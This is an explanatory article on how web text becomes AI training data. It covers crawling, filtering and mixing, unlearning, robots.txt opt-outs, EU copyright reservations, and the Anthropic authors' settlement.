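# Who controls the data AI models are trained on, and how much it matters

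## How text becomes training data, and who decides along the way

A large language model is a computer program that writes by predicting, piece by piece, what text should come next. It learns nearly everything it can say from a collection of text called its training corpus, and developers take most of that text from public web pages. Newspapers, novelists, forum users, governments and speakers of small languages have supplied the AI industry's main raw material, usually without being asked. Many of them now want a say in how companies use it.

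Developers have most of the control over a training corpus because they decide what to keep and how often to repeat it. Website owners can refuse future copying, provided the copier complies, but they can seldom recall copies that already exist. Removing any one source usually changes a model's general ability very little, because other pages carry the same facts. A source can have more effect if few people write about its subject, or if someone planted it to produce one specific behaviour.

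### From a web page to a finished model

A historian who puts an essay about a local canal on her own website decides whether to publish it openly or behind a login. She can also add a robots.txt file to specify which pages crawlers (programs that visit and copy web pages) may fetch, though a crawler can ignore it. After that, other people decide what happens to the essay.

The large AI companies run their own crawlers, but many corpora start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has copied public web pages since 2007 and gives the archive away. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) puts a single month's crawl at 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, which is still only a sample of the web. In *URL seeds?*, Allison (2024) asked on a public mailing list how the crawl gets its starting pages. The Common Crawl engineer Sebastian Nagel replied that each registered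 domain receives a quota that depends on its harmonic centrality. Common Crawl explains that this measures how close a domain is to all other domains in the web of links. It is the sum of 1/*d* over all the other domains, where *d* is the number of links on the shortest path between that domain and the one being scored. A domain one link away adds 1, and a domain four links away adds a quarter. A national newspaper scores high and the historian's site scores low, so the crawler may copy thousands of the newspaper's pages and one or two of hers before anyone has judged her essay.

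The crawler also returns less often to pages that rarely change. Greg Lindahl, Common Crawl's chief technology officer, wrote that this makes it hard to say what fraction of a given site the archive holds (Common Crawl, 2026).

Once the essay is in the archive, it tends to stay there. Common Crawl's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025) states that the crawler honours robots.txt. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) points out that it does so only at the time of crawling, so copies made before a site opts out remain in the archive. Common Crawl also cannot edit its archive files after publication without breaking them. When a publisher asks for removal, the organisation drops the pages from later crawls and hides the old copies from its public search tools.

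Publishers have found this unsatisfactory. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* summarises a November 2025 investigation by Alex Reisner of The Atlantic, who reported that the archive held millions of articles that readers normally pay for, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were among the companies training on it. Common Crawl denied going behind paywalls or misleading publishers. In April 2026 a group of 20 publishers that had opted out, including CNN and NBC, pressed for removal through a trade association, according to Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026). A second association sent a cease-and-desist letter in June, according to Tobitt's *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (2026). Companies that have already downloaded the archive do not receive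 the removal requests sent to Common Crawl. Common Crawl (2025) began publishing the legal opt-out requests it receives because many of those downstream users did not know about them.

Next comes filtering, the removal of unwanted kinds of documents. Most leading developers keep this stage secret. The fullest public account comes from Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, who built a family of models at the Allen Institute for AI and released all the data and code behind it. They began with 104 Common Crawl snapshots, and most of the material did not survive:

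| Stage | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Common Crawl snapshots up to the end of 2024 | 252.6 billion |
| After rules on spam, length, repetition and language | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

The language rule kept only English, so it would have removed an essay in Welsh. To remove duplicates, the team kept only the page with the latest crawl date from each cluster of near-identical pages. If a local newspaper had reprinted the canal essay, the surviving copy could well have been the newspaper's, and the historian's robots.txt file would not have applied to it.

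A small program then scored every remaining page for quality. The team had trained it to distinguish ordinary web text from good examples, which were mostly chatbot conversations and instructions with model answers, along with simple explanations from a question-and-answer forum. The score therefore measured how closely a page resembled a helpful answer, not how accurate it was, and a dense piece of archival history might score poorly.

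Other developers filter differently. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes an extra classifier for prohibited content and two quality filters that the developers made from an existing language model. *OPEN-1B* (2026) added no new filters and relied on those of the public datasets it combined, so its training data reflects the choices of curators who had no part in building the model.

Mixing determines how much of each kind of text a model is trained on. Ettinger and colleagues sorted their web pages into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers. They trained many tiny models, each on a different mixture, and measured how well each one predicted the correct text in a set of tests. They used the results to estimate how any mixture would perform, and chose the one with the best predicted average. It had a far larger share of science and software text than the web does. In a trial with larger models, it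 improved the average score but lowered scores on 13 of the 54 tasks. Using tests that emphasized coding or mathematics produced a different mixture, so the people who choose the tests largely decide what data the model is trained on.

Within each topic, the team also repeated the highest-scoring pages, which is called upsampling. In one illustration, the bottom 40% of pages are removed and the top 5% appear seven times.

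The model now goes through pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which it learns to predict the next token in the corpus. A token is the unit of text that a model reads, about three quarters of an English word. Midtraining is a shorter stage that follows, using selected material. Olmo 3's midtraining covered 100 billion tokens, compared with nearly six trillion in its pretraining mix. Only about 27% of the midtraining tokens came from ordinary web pages, and the team labelled more than half as synthetic, mostly text that AI models had written or rewritten. One portion consisted of Reddit discussions that another company's model had turned into multiple-choice questions, which the original posters would hardly recognize as their own words.

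Finally, post-training turns this base model into an assistant, using chosen examples, judgements of which answers are better, and rewards for correct solutions. The developer selects or commissions nearly all of this material. Post-training does not use the canal essay directly.

### Three kinds of control

The people along this route have different powers. Website owners, authors and users mostly ask to keep data out, which works best before the first copy exists. Almost anyone who can publish online in quantity, including companies and governments, can try to add data, although filters may discard what they publish. Developers and the curators whose datasets they reuse choose the mixture.

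Control over the corpus differs from influence on the model. A newspaper can block every crawler without changing the model, if other sites have reprinted its stories. Someone with no say over the corpus can change how a model responds to a rare phrase, if enough of the pages they plant get through the filters. A developer can also change an assistant's behaviour in post-training without changing the corpus.

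### Testing whether data matters

To find out what a set of documents contributes, train one model with it and another without it, keep everything else the same, and compare them. Write *V(D)* for the score on some test of a model trained on corpus *D*, and *F* for the documents in question. The effect of *F* is then

*V(D) − V(D without F)*.

Fan and colleagues used a leave-one-out comparison to test the effect of excluding pages whose owners had opted out of AI crawling. Models trained with and without those pages had almost the same general knowledge.

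Part of the explanation is that copies of some of the excluded text remained in the corpus. The researchers searched it for documents that shared fifty consecutive words or tokens with pages from the New York Times website. Before they removed the sites that had opted out, 0.354% of documents matched. Afterwards, 0.267% still did, and when the researchers read the matches, they found that many were republished articles. Facts spread even more widely, since any site can restate them in its own words.

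This exposes a weakness of the test. Suppose that two pages state the same fact and that a model needs only one of them to learn it. Removing either page alone changes nothing, so each has a measured effect of zero, even though removing both would lose the fact. Another method, Data Shapley, averages a document's contribution over all subsets of the corpus and would give each page half the credit, but it requires a new training run for every subset, which is impractical at this scale. A near-zero result therefore means that the rest of the corpus can replace the missing documents. The model may still have learned from them, and a thousand publishers leaving together could have a larger effect than one leaving alone.

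The choice of test matters just as much, because a general knowledge exam will not show that the training data has lost its only good account of a particular canal.

Developers often run a version of the comparison that needs less computing. For midtraining, Ettinger and colleagues typically took a partly trained model, continued training it on five billion tokens of a candidate dataset mixed with five billion of web text, and compared it with a model continued on ten billion tokens of web text alone. They included the rewritten Reddit discussions after this test showed a gain of three points on MMLU, a widely used exam of general knowledge. Writers and publishers can seldom run such tests because they have neither the corpus nor the computers. Developers are therefore best placed to measure what a source is worth, though they might also have to pay for it.

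### A million words

Suppose that the historian is prolific and has a million words online. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 1.3 million tokens. FineWeb, a public corpus made from Common Crawl, holds over 15 trillion tokens of English, as Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, describe it. Her share is

1.33 million ÷ 15 trillion ≈ 0.000000089,

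or about nine parts in a hundred million. One token in every eleven million is hers.

The figure is good evidence that she has almost no bargaining power on her own. If she withdrew everything, the model's grammar, arithmetic and general knowledge would almost certainly stay the same, and no developer would notice a difference in its test scores.

That share is a poor guide to how often her work appears in training. FineWeb's makers removed duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, so a page that stays online for years can recur. Li and colleagues counted 118 million articles from one large category of news in the FineWeb collections, and 58 million would remain if each appeared only once. The way developers mix their data can change her share further. It would fall to zero if all her work landed in a tier that Olmo 3's developers discarded. If it all landed in a top tier that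 they repeated seven times, it would make up about 1.6 parts per million of their corpus, about 18 times the original share.

The share also doesn't measure how much of the text on a given subject is hers. She may have written most of what exists about the canal, and without her work a model could end up guessing at an answer it would otherwise get right. English Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks made up only 0.04% of the tokens in the Olmo 3 mix, but hardly anyone would use that figure to measure how much they contribute to models.

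### Taking data back out

If the historian objects only after the model is finished, deleting her essay from the corpus does not change the model. Each batch of training text slightly adjusts a great many of the model's internal numbers, and later batches adjust the same numbers again, so no separate part of the model contains the essay.

The sure way to remove an essay from a model is to train the model again without it, but nobody will do that for one essay. The full process took about 56 days on 1,024 specialised processors for the larger Olmo 3 model. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million, and the leading commercial models are far bigger.

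Machine unlearning is the search for a way to make a trained model forget certain documents without retraining it from scratch. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* for a strict definition, under which a method succeeds if the model it produces is indistinguishable, within a stated tolerance, from one trained from scratch on everything except those documents. Because training involves chance, the comparison is between the ranges of models that each procedure could produce.

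Most of what researchers call unlearning does not meet that standard. The usual methods make certain outputs less likely, scramble the model's internal response to a topic, overwrite one fact with another, or teach the model to say that it does not know. The knowledge often remains in the model. Yoon and colleagues review work in which testers recovered supposedly forgotten material by rephrasing a question or asking it in another language. In other studies, a little further training or compressing the model to save memory brought it back. Existing methods also often fail to remove behaviour caused by deliberately planted documents. A January survey, *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), is somewhat more hopeful, concluding that selective forgetting is possible but that current methods are immature and trade completeness against practicality and robustness.

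How much this matters depends on the complaint. Someone who wants a chatbot to stop giving out a home address needs only suppression that withstands attempts to get around it, and Yoon and colleagues accept that this is often enough. An author who objects to a company profiting from her work gains little from suppression, because the model keeps whatever skill it drew from her writing. Even after perfect unlearning, the model could still describe the canal if the local newspaper's reprint stayed in the corpus.

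## Websites that tell AI crawlers to stay out

A website owner who wants to keep pages out of training corpora usually starts with robots.txt, a plain text file at a fixed address on the site. A compliant crawler fetches this file first and checks every page against it. The historian with the canal essay might write:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
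Disallow: /drafts/
Allow: /drafts/canal-map/
```

GPTBot is OpenAI's crawler and CCBot is Common Crawl's. The slash stands for the whole site, so neither may fetch anything. The asterisk covers every crawler without a group of its own. Those crawlers may fetch everything outside the drafts folder. Inside it, they may fetch only the map, because when more than one rule matches a page, the rule with the longest path applies.

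Her file has no group for ClaudeBot, Anthropic's crawler, so ClaudeBot is allowed to copy the essay. She could add one, and another for each company she hears of, but she won't hear of them all, and a crawler launched next month will be allowed by default. According to Google's documentation, no special crawler collects pages for Gemini, its family of AI models. Google's ordinary crawlers collect them, and owners can refuse the AI use by listing the name "Google-Extended" in robots.txt. When the company introduced that name in September 2023, Google's *An update on web publisher controls* warned that publishers would face growing complexity as AI applications expanded.

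*Who sets the consent signal* (Lawenda, 2026) studied how websites in five European countries block AI crawlers by name. Among sites that refused AI training this way, between 20% (in Poland) and 42% (in Slovakia) named only one company's crawlers. In Hungary, only 18% of these sites also blocked CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. Common Crawl could still copy the rest, and the companies those sites had blocked could get the copies from it.

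The number of websites refusing AI crawlers rose quickly after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. By the end of 2023, 48% of the top news sites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawlers, according to a Reuters Institute count that Lawenda cites. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) audited the sites behind three training corpora and described a rapid decline in the data open to AI developers. Restrictive rules covered 26.5% of the 2,000 sites that supplied the most tokens, but only 3.4% of a random sample. A simple count of refusing sites therefore understates how much text they withhold. It also doesn't show that reputable news sites refuse far more often than sites that publish misinformation.

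### One entry for every company

On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, submitted a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the same day that they would adopt it. A site can use it to refuse AI training by all participating companies at once:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
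Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The first line names a purpose where a crawler's name would normally go. The other lines work as they do in any robots.txt group, so this site refuses training on everything except its press kit. Kelley added no new commands to the format, which was practical because Google's software discards robots.txt lines it doesn't recognise (Sasson, 2026, *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*).

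*Gemeinsames robots.txt-Signal gegen KI-Training* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that even an asterisk group barring every crawler from the whole site does not count as a refusal of training. A list of named crawlers does not count either. A site without the new group has expressed no preference under the scheme, and no robots.txt file on the web had that group when Kelley submitted the draft. The entry governs use but not copying, so a company that honours it may still fetch the page. An owner who objects to the traffic needs the older rules as well.

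The companies' commitments differ in firmness. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, compared the announcements:

| Company | Commitment | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Honour the signal for training, with separate controls for live answers | From 1 February 2027 |
| Google | Treat the signal as a refusal of Google-Extended, unless the site has a rule for Google-Extended | Early 2027 |
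| OpenAI | Honour the signal alongside its existing crawler controls | "In the coming months" |
| Anthropic | Has started building support | None given |

Google is aiming for its date but has not promised to meet it. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* calls the effort voluntary and leaves the details for a later update, so nobody yet knows which rule will take precedence if a site's shared entry conflicts with its rule for GPTBot. Meta has not committed to the signal. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Meta spokesman Andy Stone wrote that the company strongly supports publishers' ability to express preferences.

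The same three lines will also have different effects at different companies. Google-Extended covers both training and "grounding", which means fetching web pages while a chatbot is answering and giving them to the model to use. Google's Gemini app will therefore no longer ground its answers in pages from a site that uses the shared entry. The site's owner can reverse this by explicitly allowing Google-Extended, but that also permits training. Sasson found no way in Google's documentation to allow one without the other.

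Microsoft's new controls let a site refuse training and still appear in AI answers, or appear in Microsoft's own products while staying out of the grounding service that it sells to other businesses. Many sites now refuse AI use by Microsoft with two older page tags, NoArchive and NoCache, which stop working for that purpose on 1 March 2027. Even before then, once Microsoft detects one of the new controls anywhere on a site, it ignores the old tags on every page, so an owner who updates only a few pages could remove the protection from all the others.

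### Where the proposal stands at the IETF

Anyone may submit a draft to the IETF, and people submit more than a thousand a year. Alissa Cooper, who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, stresses in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026) that Kelley's has no formal standing. The IETF's AI Preferences group, which has worked on the problem for nearly two years, had already adopted two other drafts. One defines the uses that a site can allow or refuse. The other, IETF's *AI Preference Attachment* (2025), specifies how to attach those choices to pages, with a new kind of robots.txt line:

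```
Content-Usage: /essays/ train-ai=n
```

Kelley's version does less, but existing crawlers could read it sooner. Cooper expects it may become the standard in practice whatever the IETF decides, because the largest search and AI companies will support it. Abu-Fadel quotes Alex Springer, technical lead at the publishers' coalition SPUR, as calling the companies' joint endorsement of an unreviewed draft "the antithesis" of the standards process.

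Kelley took the meaning of "AI training" from the group's first draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), which the group has yet to agree on. The draft defines it as using a file to change the learned parameters of a generative model, the internal numbers that training adjusts. That would include fine-tuning as well as pretraining. The definition excludes models that only sort, rank or score, so a developer could still train a quality filter on a page whose publisher had refused AI training. It also excludes models that only find pages and send readers to them, which count as search.

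The definition is less clear about text that a model has rewritten, such as the Reddit discussions in Olmo 3's midtraining data. Under Keller and Thomson's terms, giving a model a page to rewrite looks like "AI use", a separate category that Kelley's entry doesn't cover. The developer then trains on the new text, not the original page. A strict reader could say that the page still helped change a model's parameters, and the draft doesn't settle the question.

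### Platforms that refuse for their customers

Few sites refuse AI training. In October 2026, Lawenda visited every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain that Common Crawl had recorded, mostly between July and September. Of the 3,445,751 sites that responded, 45,837 (1.3%) refused training. The rate ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic.

A site counted if its robots.txt barred a known AI crawler from the whole site, if it carried a machine-readable line or tag against training, or if certain files contained a refusal in ordinary language. Blocks on all crawlers did not count because they don't mention AI use. Including them would have raised the range only to 1.19–4.03%. Refusals in terms of service were rarer, appearing on fewer than one site in a thousand in every country.

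The study's main contribution is to show who wrote these refusals. Most owners never edit robots.txt, because the company that hosts their site or shop generates it. Lawenda matched each file against the templates of known platforms and found a huge gap between settings that start switched on and settings that start switched off:

| Service | How it sets the refusal | Share of its sites that refuse |
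|---|---|---|
| IdoSell (Polish online shops) | On unless the merchant changes it | 95.2% |
| Shoptet (Czech, Slovak and Hungarian online shops) | On unless the merchant changes it | 60.3% to 67.0% |
| Cloudflare's managed robots.txt | Off until the customer turns it on | 0.32% to 2.09% |
| Squarespace | Off until the customer turns it on | 0.19% |

Platform and hosting defaults produced 78% of the refusals on the Czech list and 71% on the Slovak one, against 15% to 20% in the other three countries. Nearly all of the Czech and Slovak share came from Shoptet, a platform for online shops. Archived copies of 25 Shoptet shops show that the refusal appeared on 23 of them between early August and mid-September 2026, which suggests a single software release. Assuming that the shops would otherwise have published no refusal, this one company's product decision more than quadrupled the measured Czech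 rate within weeks, from 0.84% to 3.82%. Without Shoptet's default, the Slovak rate would be 0.88% instead of 2.94%.

However, those shares come from Common Crawl's own lists, which are skewed because sites that block CCBot seldom get onto them. To measure the effect, Lawenda drew 10,000 domains at random from the public register of all Slovak domains. In that sample, 4.30% of reachable sites refused, compared with 2.94% on the list. Platform defaults accounted for only 30% of the refusals, and files written for a single site accounted for 47%. So for Slovakia, about a third is a better estimate of the platforms' share than about three quarters. The other countries don't publish their registers, so the size of the error there is unknown.

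Even a file that appears on only one site may not reflect much thought, since 43% of such files looked machine-generated. Deliberate refusal seems to occur mostly among large sites. Sites on a worldwide popularity list refused AI crawlers between 3.6 and 13 times as often as the rest, and 31.3% of the 131 German sites in the top 10,000 refused them.

It is hard to tell whether a default setting reflects the site owner's choice or the platform's. Shoptet describes its default refusal in its help pages and lets merchants change it, but a merchant who leaves it alone might reasonably be relying on the platform's judgement, as most people do with technical settings. Only about 1% of its shops carry a line that permits all uses. Switching on a refusal elsewhere is about as rare, which suggests that nearly everyone keeps the setting they start with. Keeping a default refusal is therefore weak evidence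 that a merchant wants to refuse, and the absence of a refusal is likewise weak evidence of consent on the many sites whose platforms never write one.

The site owner may also have no right to decide whether AI crawlers can use the work on the site. Photographers and freelance writers often keep the copyright in work that appears on someone else's site, and they cannot edit that site's robots.txt. Keller and Thomson warn that a preference in robots.txt shows only that a server issued it, not whose preference it was. Earlier web signals, such as the Do Not Track setting in browsers, depended on companies accepting them as the user's own choice. An AI company could similarly justify ignoring a platform's default settings by arguing that site owners did not choose them.

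Lawenda describes three designs for platforms. They can refuse AI crawlers by default and tell site owners, ask owners during setup, or leave the setting off. Asking gives the best evidence that owners made a real choice, but it would probably protect fewer of them than refusing by default, because some would click past the question.

Shoptet's refusals use Content Signals, a format that the internet company Cloudflare introduced in 2025, instead of the new shared entry, so under Kelley's rules its shops have expressed no preference. Shoptet could fix that for all of them with another release.

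### Do crawlers comply?

A program can still fetch a page that robots.txt forbids. Google says its common crawlers always follow the file when they crawl automatically. But Google ignores the file for some fetches that a user triggers, for example by asking a tool to open a page.

Lawenda's Slovak sample offers indirect evidence that Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, respects blocks. Sites that blocked CCBot made up 2.75% of those missing from Common Crawl's list but only 0.35% of those on it. Some of the blocking sites on the list may have added the block after Common Crawl's last visit. *Scrapers Selectively Respect Robots.txt Directives*, a large 2025 study by Kim, Bock and colleagues, suggests that other operators are less consistent.

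One recent statistic sounds more damning than it is. The monitoring company ScalePost counted roughly a billion requests by the crawlers of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in 30 days, on more than 50 publishers' properties, and only 0.15% of them were for robots.txt, as Abu-Fadel reports. But a crawler needs to read the file only now and then, and can apply it to thousands of pages. The calculation is

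1,000,000,000 × 0.0015 ÷ 50 ÷ 30 = 1,000,

or up to a thousand readings per property per day on average. That would be plenty to keep up with changes. The average could conceal a crawler that never checks, however, and the count says nothing about whether the crawlers did as the files asked.

Owners who don't want to rely on crawlers obeying robots.txt can block them at the network level. Many sites deliver their pages through Cloudflare's network, where Cloudflare can reject a crawler's request before it reaches the site. Since July 2025 it has asked the owners of new domains whether to block AI crawlers. Blocking works only if Cloudflare can recognise the crawler, which is much harder when the crawler imitates an ordinary visitor's browser.

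Google collects pages for search and for Gemini with the same crawlers, so a site that blocks them at the network level to keep its pages out of Gemini also gives up Google search. To refuse only Gemini, the owner has to add a line to robots.txt and trust Google to follow it. Network blocks don't appear in a site's files, so surveys like Lawenda's miss them and undercount refusals.

### What a refusal leaves uncovered

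All four companies could keep their promises and still buy text from third-party scrapers or use sources such as Common Crawl. Paul Bannister, chief strategy officer at the media company Raptive, called the shared entry "window dressing" for this reason, Abu-Fadel reports, though he saw some value in it as one more tool among many. The working group's definition partly answers his objection because it covers what a company does with a page, not how it got the page. A company that followed the definition literally would check the site's preference before training on a purchased copy. None of the four has publicly promised to do so, which makes this the most serious of the objections. In the meantime, a site owner can block Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, by name.

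Copies on other sites, such as the republished newspaper articles that Fan and colleagues found, are harder to deal with. A newspaper could require in its syndication contracts that partners refuse training on its articles. That would cover licensed reprints, but not pirated copies or another outlet's summary of the same story.

A refusal also applies only to future crawling, and nothing in the four announcements commits the companies to delete pages they have already copied. How much this matters depends on the site. A news publisher earns most of its money from new stories, and a refusal made today covers the ones it hasn't published yet. The historian's essay has not changed in years, so her refusal mainly prevents new copies of a text that developers probably already have.

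Many publishers now worry less about training than about chatbots that fetch their articles live and answer questions without sending readers to the site. Kelley's entry doesn't cover this. Cooper finds the omission notable because the two companies with almost all of the web search market have backed the proposal and could have let sites accept search and refuse training in one step. The working group has mostly agreed on how to define search but is still arguing about how to define live use by AI.

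Separate controls for live use do exist, including Microsoft's grounding preference. PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle* reports that by June 2026 Google had launched a test version of a control for the AI answers in its search engine, after Britain's competition regulator imposed a binding requirement. A site that refuses live use will appear less often in AI answers. Refusing training need not have that effect, although it currently does in Google's Gemini app.

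Springer also objects that the scheme treats training as permitted unless a publisher refuses. The wording of the working group's draft is more neutral. It assigns the value "unknown" where a site has expressed no preference, and leaves each company to decide how to treat that value. But if a company trains on "unknown" pages, publishers do have to refuse to keep their work out, as Springer says. Requiring permission first would put nearly all of the web off limits, because few owners ever change a setting. Developers would call that requirement unworkable, though many authors would see it as the ordinary rule of copyright.

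### When a refusal has legal force

In the United States, courts are still deciding whether developers can legally train on copyrighted work without permission. In the European Union, Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone, including a commercial AI developer, copy works they can lawfully access to carry out text and data mining, the computer analysis of large collections. Under Article 4(3), this permission does not apply if the rightholder has expressly reserved the use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for material online. European law therefore also allows copying by default, but once an owner has made a valid reservation, the developer needs a licence or some other exception.

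Under Article 53(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act, companies that offer general-purpose models must have a policy for detecting such reservations and respecting them. A voluntary Code of Practice fills in the details, and its signatories commit to following machine-readable preferences. According to Cooper, most of the largest American and European model companies have signed it. *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes a post in which Google describes the shared entry as consistent with the code, which recognises robots.txt as a primary method.

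Lawenda explains in a legal appendix that following the code does not prove compliance with copyright law, and that reservations made by other appropriate means remain in force. A court might therefore still find that a Shoptet shop's shared Content Signals line is a valid reservation, even though it does not count under Kelley's scheme.

Nobody has settled which forms of reservation are valid. The European Commission ran a consultation from December 2025 to January 2026 to help it draw up a list of accepted formats, but had not published one by October. National laws also differ. In Germany, a reservation for online works is valid only if it is machine-readable. Poland also requires metadata, and it is unclear whether a robots.txt line alone supplies it. Slovak law does not require any particular form.

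In the leading German case, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, an association that compiles image datasets for AI training. In 2024 the Regional Court of Hamburg remarked, without having to decide the point, that a disclaimer in ordinary language may be machine-readable. The legal scholar João Pedro Quintais objected that this contradicts the directive's recitals. On appeal in December 2025, the Higher Regional Court called the question disputed, though it described the machine-readability requirement as open to any technology. It also treated a picture agency's reservation as Kneschke's own, because the agency held a contractual licence.

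That last point could help platforms that refuse on their customers' behalf, but the comparison is imperfect because a picture agency deals in the rights to the photographs, while a company like Shoptet only hosts the shop. Lawenda considers the legal status of such defaults unsettled. Germany's Federal Court of Justice scheduled a hearing in the Kneschke case for 3 September 2026 and had not ruled by October.

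Courts elsewhere have considered robots.txt more directly. In 2024, the Budapest Court of Appeal accepted it as a machine-readable objection in a dispute over a search engine. The same year, in a case about a news monitoring service, the District Court of Amsterdam found that a file excluding only certain AI crawlers was insufficient. Naming crawlers one by one can therefore be legally inadequate as well as ineffective in practice. The shared entry would avoid part of the problem because it applies to any crawler, but it covers only AI training. A publisher that also wants to keep out a monitoring service would have to reserve its rights against that use separately.

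In *Like Company v Google Ireland*, a Hungarian court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether training a language model reproduces the works it is trained on, and whether Article 4 applies to training. The case was still pending in October 2026. If the Court answers yes to both, developers will generally need a licence only where the owner has made a valid reservation. If it finds that training reproduces nothing, a reservation would still affect the copying done before training. If it finds that training does reproduce works but Article 4 doesn't cover it, developers would need permission or another exception for every protected page, including the great majority whose owners made no reservation.

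## Authors, the Anthropic settlement and paid licences

A robots.txt file does little for a novelist, because AI companies mostly get books by buying them, licensing them from publishers or downloading them from pirate libraries. Writers in the United States have sued and won one very large payment, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. The novelist Andrea Bartz and the non-fiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson began that class action in 2024.

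### How Anthropic got the books

To build a central library of digital books, Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, mostly from Library Genesis (LibGen) and Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). Later it bought millions of printed books, many of them second-hand, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. It trained models on selections from this library.

Anthropic's defence was fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* lists the four main factors courts weigh: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken, and the effect on the work's market or value. A use with a new purpose counts as "transformative", which helps the copier on the first factor.

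On 23 June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled separately on each kind of copying. He held that training was fair use, because the models learned from the books to produce new text, and the authors did not allege that Claude had given users copies of their work. Scanning purchased books was also fair use, since Anthropic had only replaced a paper copy with a digital one. Keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not fair use. Anthropic could have paid for those books, and Alsup did not accept that a later plan to train on some of them excused the piracy.

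The ruling gave authors a strong claim for damages but almost no control over whether developers train on their books. Under Alsup's reasoning, a developer that buys a book may train on it without the author's permission. If the copy is second-hand, the author earns nothing from the sale.

### What the settlement required

Alsup then allowed the three writers to sue on behalf of everyone who held the copyright to a qualifying book. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement. The final list had 482,460 works, so Anthropic could in theory have owed about $72 billion. It agreed to settle for $1.5 billion before the trial.

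In its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California calls the payment of about $3,000 per work fair, noting that it is four times the usual statutory minimum of $750. By April 2026 owners had filed claims for 91.3% of the listed works. Only 350 valid opt-outs arrived on time, covering 1,802 works.

The list is far shorter than the seven million downloads, partly because many downloads were duplicates. To be listed, a book also needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, and a timely registration with the US Copyright Office. Publishers often handle registration, and some had neglected it. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) quotes an author whose publisher had registered only two of her five books, so she lost the payment for the other three.

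The settlement agreement also required Anthropic to destroy the files it had downloaded from LibGen and PiLiMi, and any copies made from them, except where a court had ordered it to preserve evidence. It did not require Anthropic to retrain, alter or withdraw any model, and destroying the files does not change a model already trained on them.

In return, the owners gave up their claims over Anthropic's past copying and training. They kept any claims about what Claude writes and anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025. The settlement therefore gives Anthropic no licence to train on the books in future, although Alsup's ruling suggests it may not need one if it buys copies.

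### From $1.5 billion to one author

Writer Beware reproduces the novelist Courtney Milan's calculation of what is left for each book. The last line adds the default division with a publisher:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Settlement fund | $1,500,000,000 |
| Lawyers' fees | −$101,561,111 |
| Lawyers' expenses | −$2,635,197 |
| Reserve for administration | −$18,220,000 |
| Awards to the three lead plaintiffs | −$45,000 |
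| Left for owners | $1,377,538,692 |
| Per work, for 440,490 claimed works | $3,127 |
| Author's half | $1,564 |

Two co-authors who share that half equally would get $782 each. An author who has recovered the rights from the publisher can keep the full $3,127. For educational books, the split follows the contract instead of the default.

Many authors resented publishers getting half of the payment for each book. Bloomsbury had 14,087 titles on the list and could expect about $21 million, at $1,500 a title. Its authors would share the same amount, but most would be paid for only one or two books. An equal split is still better for most authors than royalties on sales, which are usually well under half.

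The money may also arrive slowly. Anthropic is paying in instalments that end in September 2027. By early September 2026, three law firms had filed two appeals over fees, and a class member had filed a notice of appeal challenging the exclusion of unregistered books. About a hundred authors and publishers who opted out have filed their own lawsuits.

### A different view of market harm

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books, which Meta, like Anthropic, had taken from pirate libraries. Meta won, but Chhabria wrote that companies in its position would often lose.

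Chhabria considered three ways in which training might harm the market for a book. One was that the model might reproduce the book, but tests had extracted no more than 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books. Another was the loss of a licence fee for training. He called that argument circular, because an author loses a fee only if the law entitles them to charge one.

His third possibility was "market dilution". A model trained on romance novels can generate almost unlimited new ones, which might reduce human authors' sales even if no sentence in them is copied. Chhabria thought this could often defeat a fair use defence, but the thirteen authors had offered hardly any evidence for it. Alsup had rejected a similar argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to an explosion of competing books.

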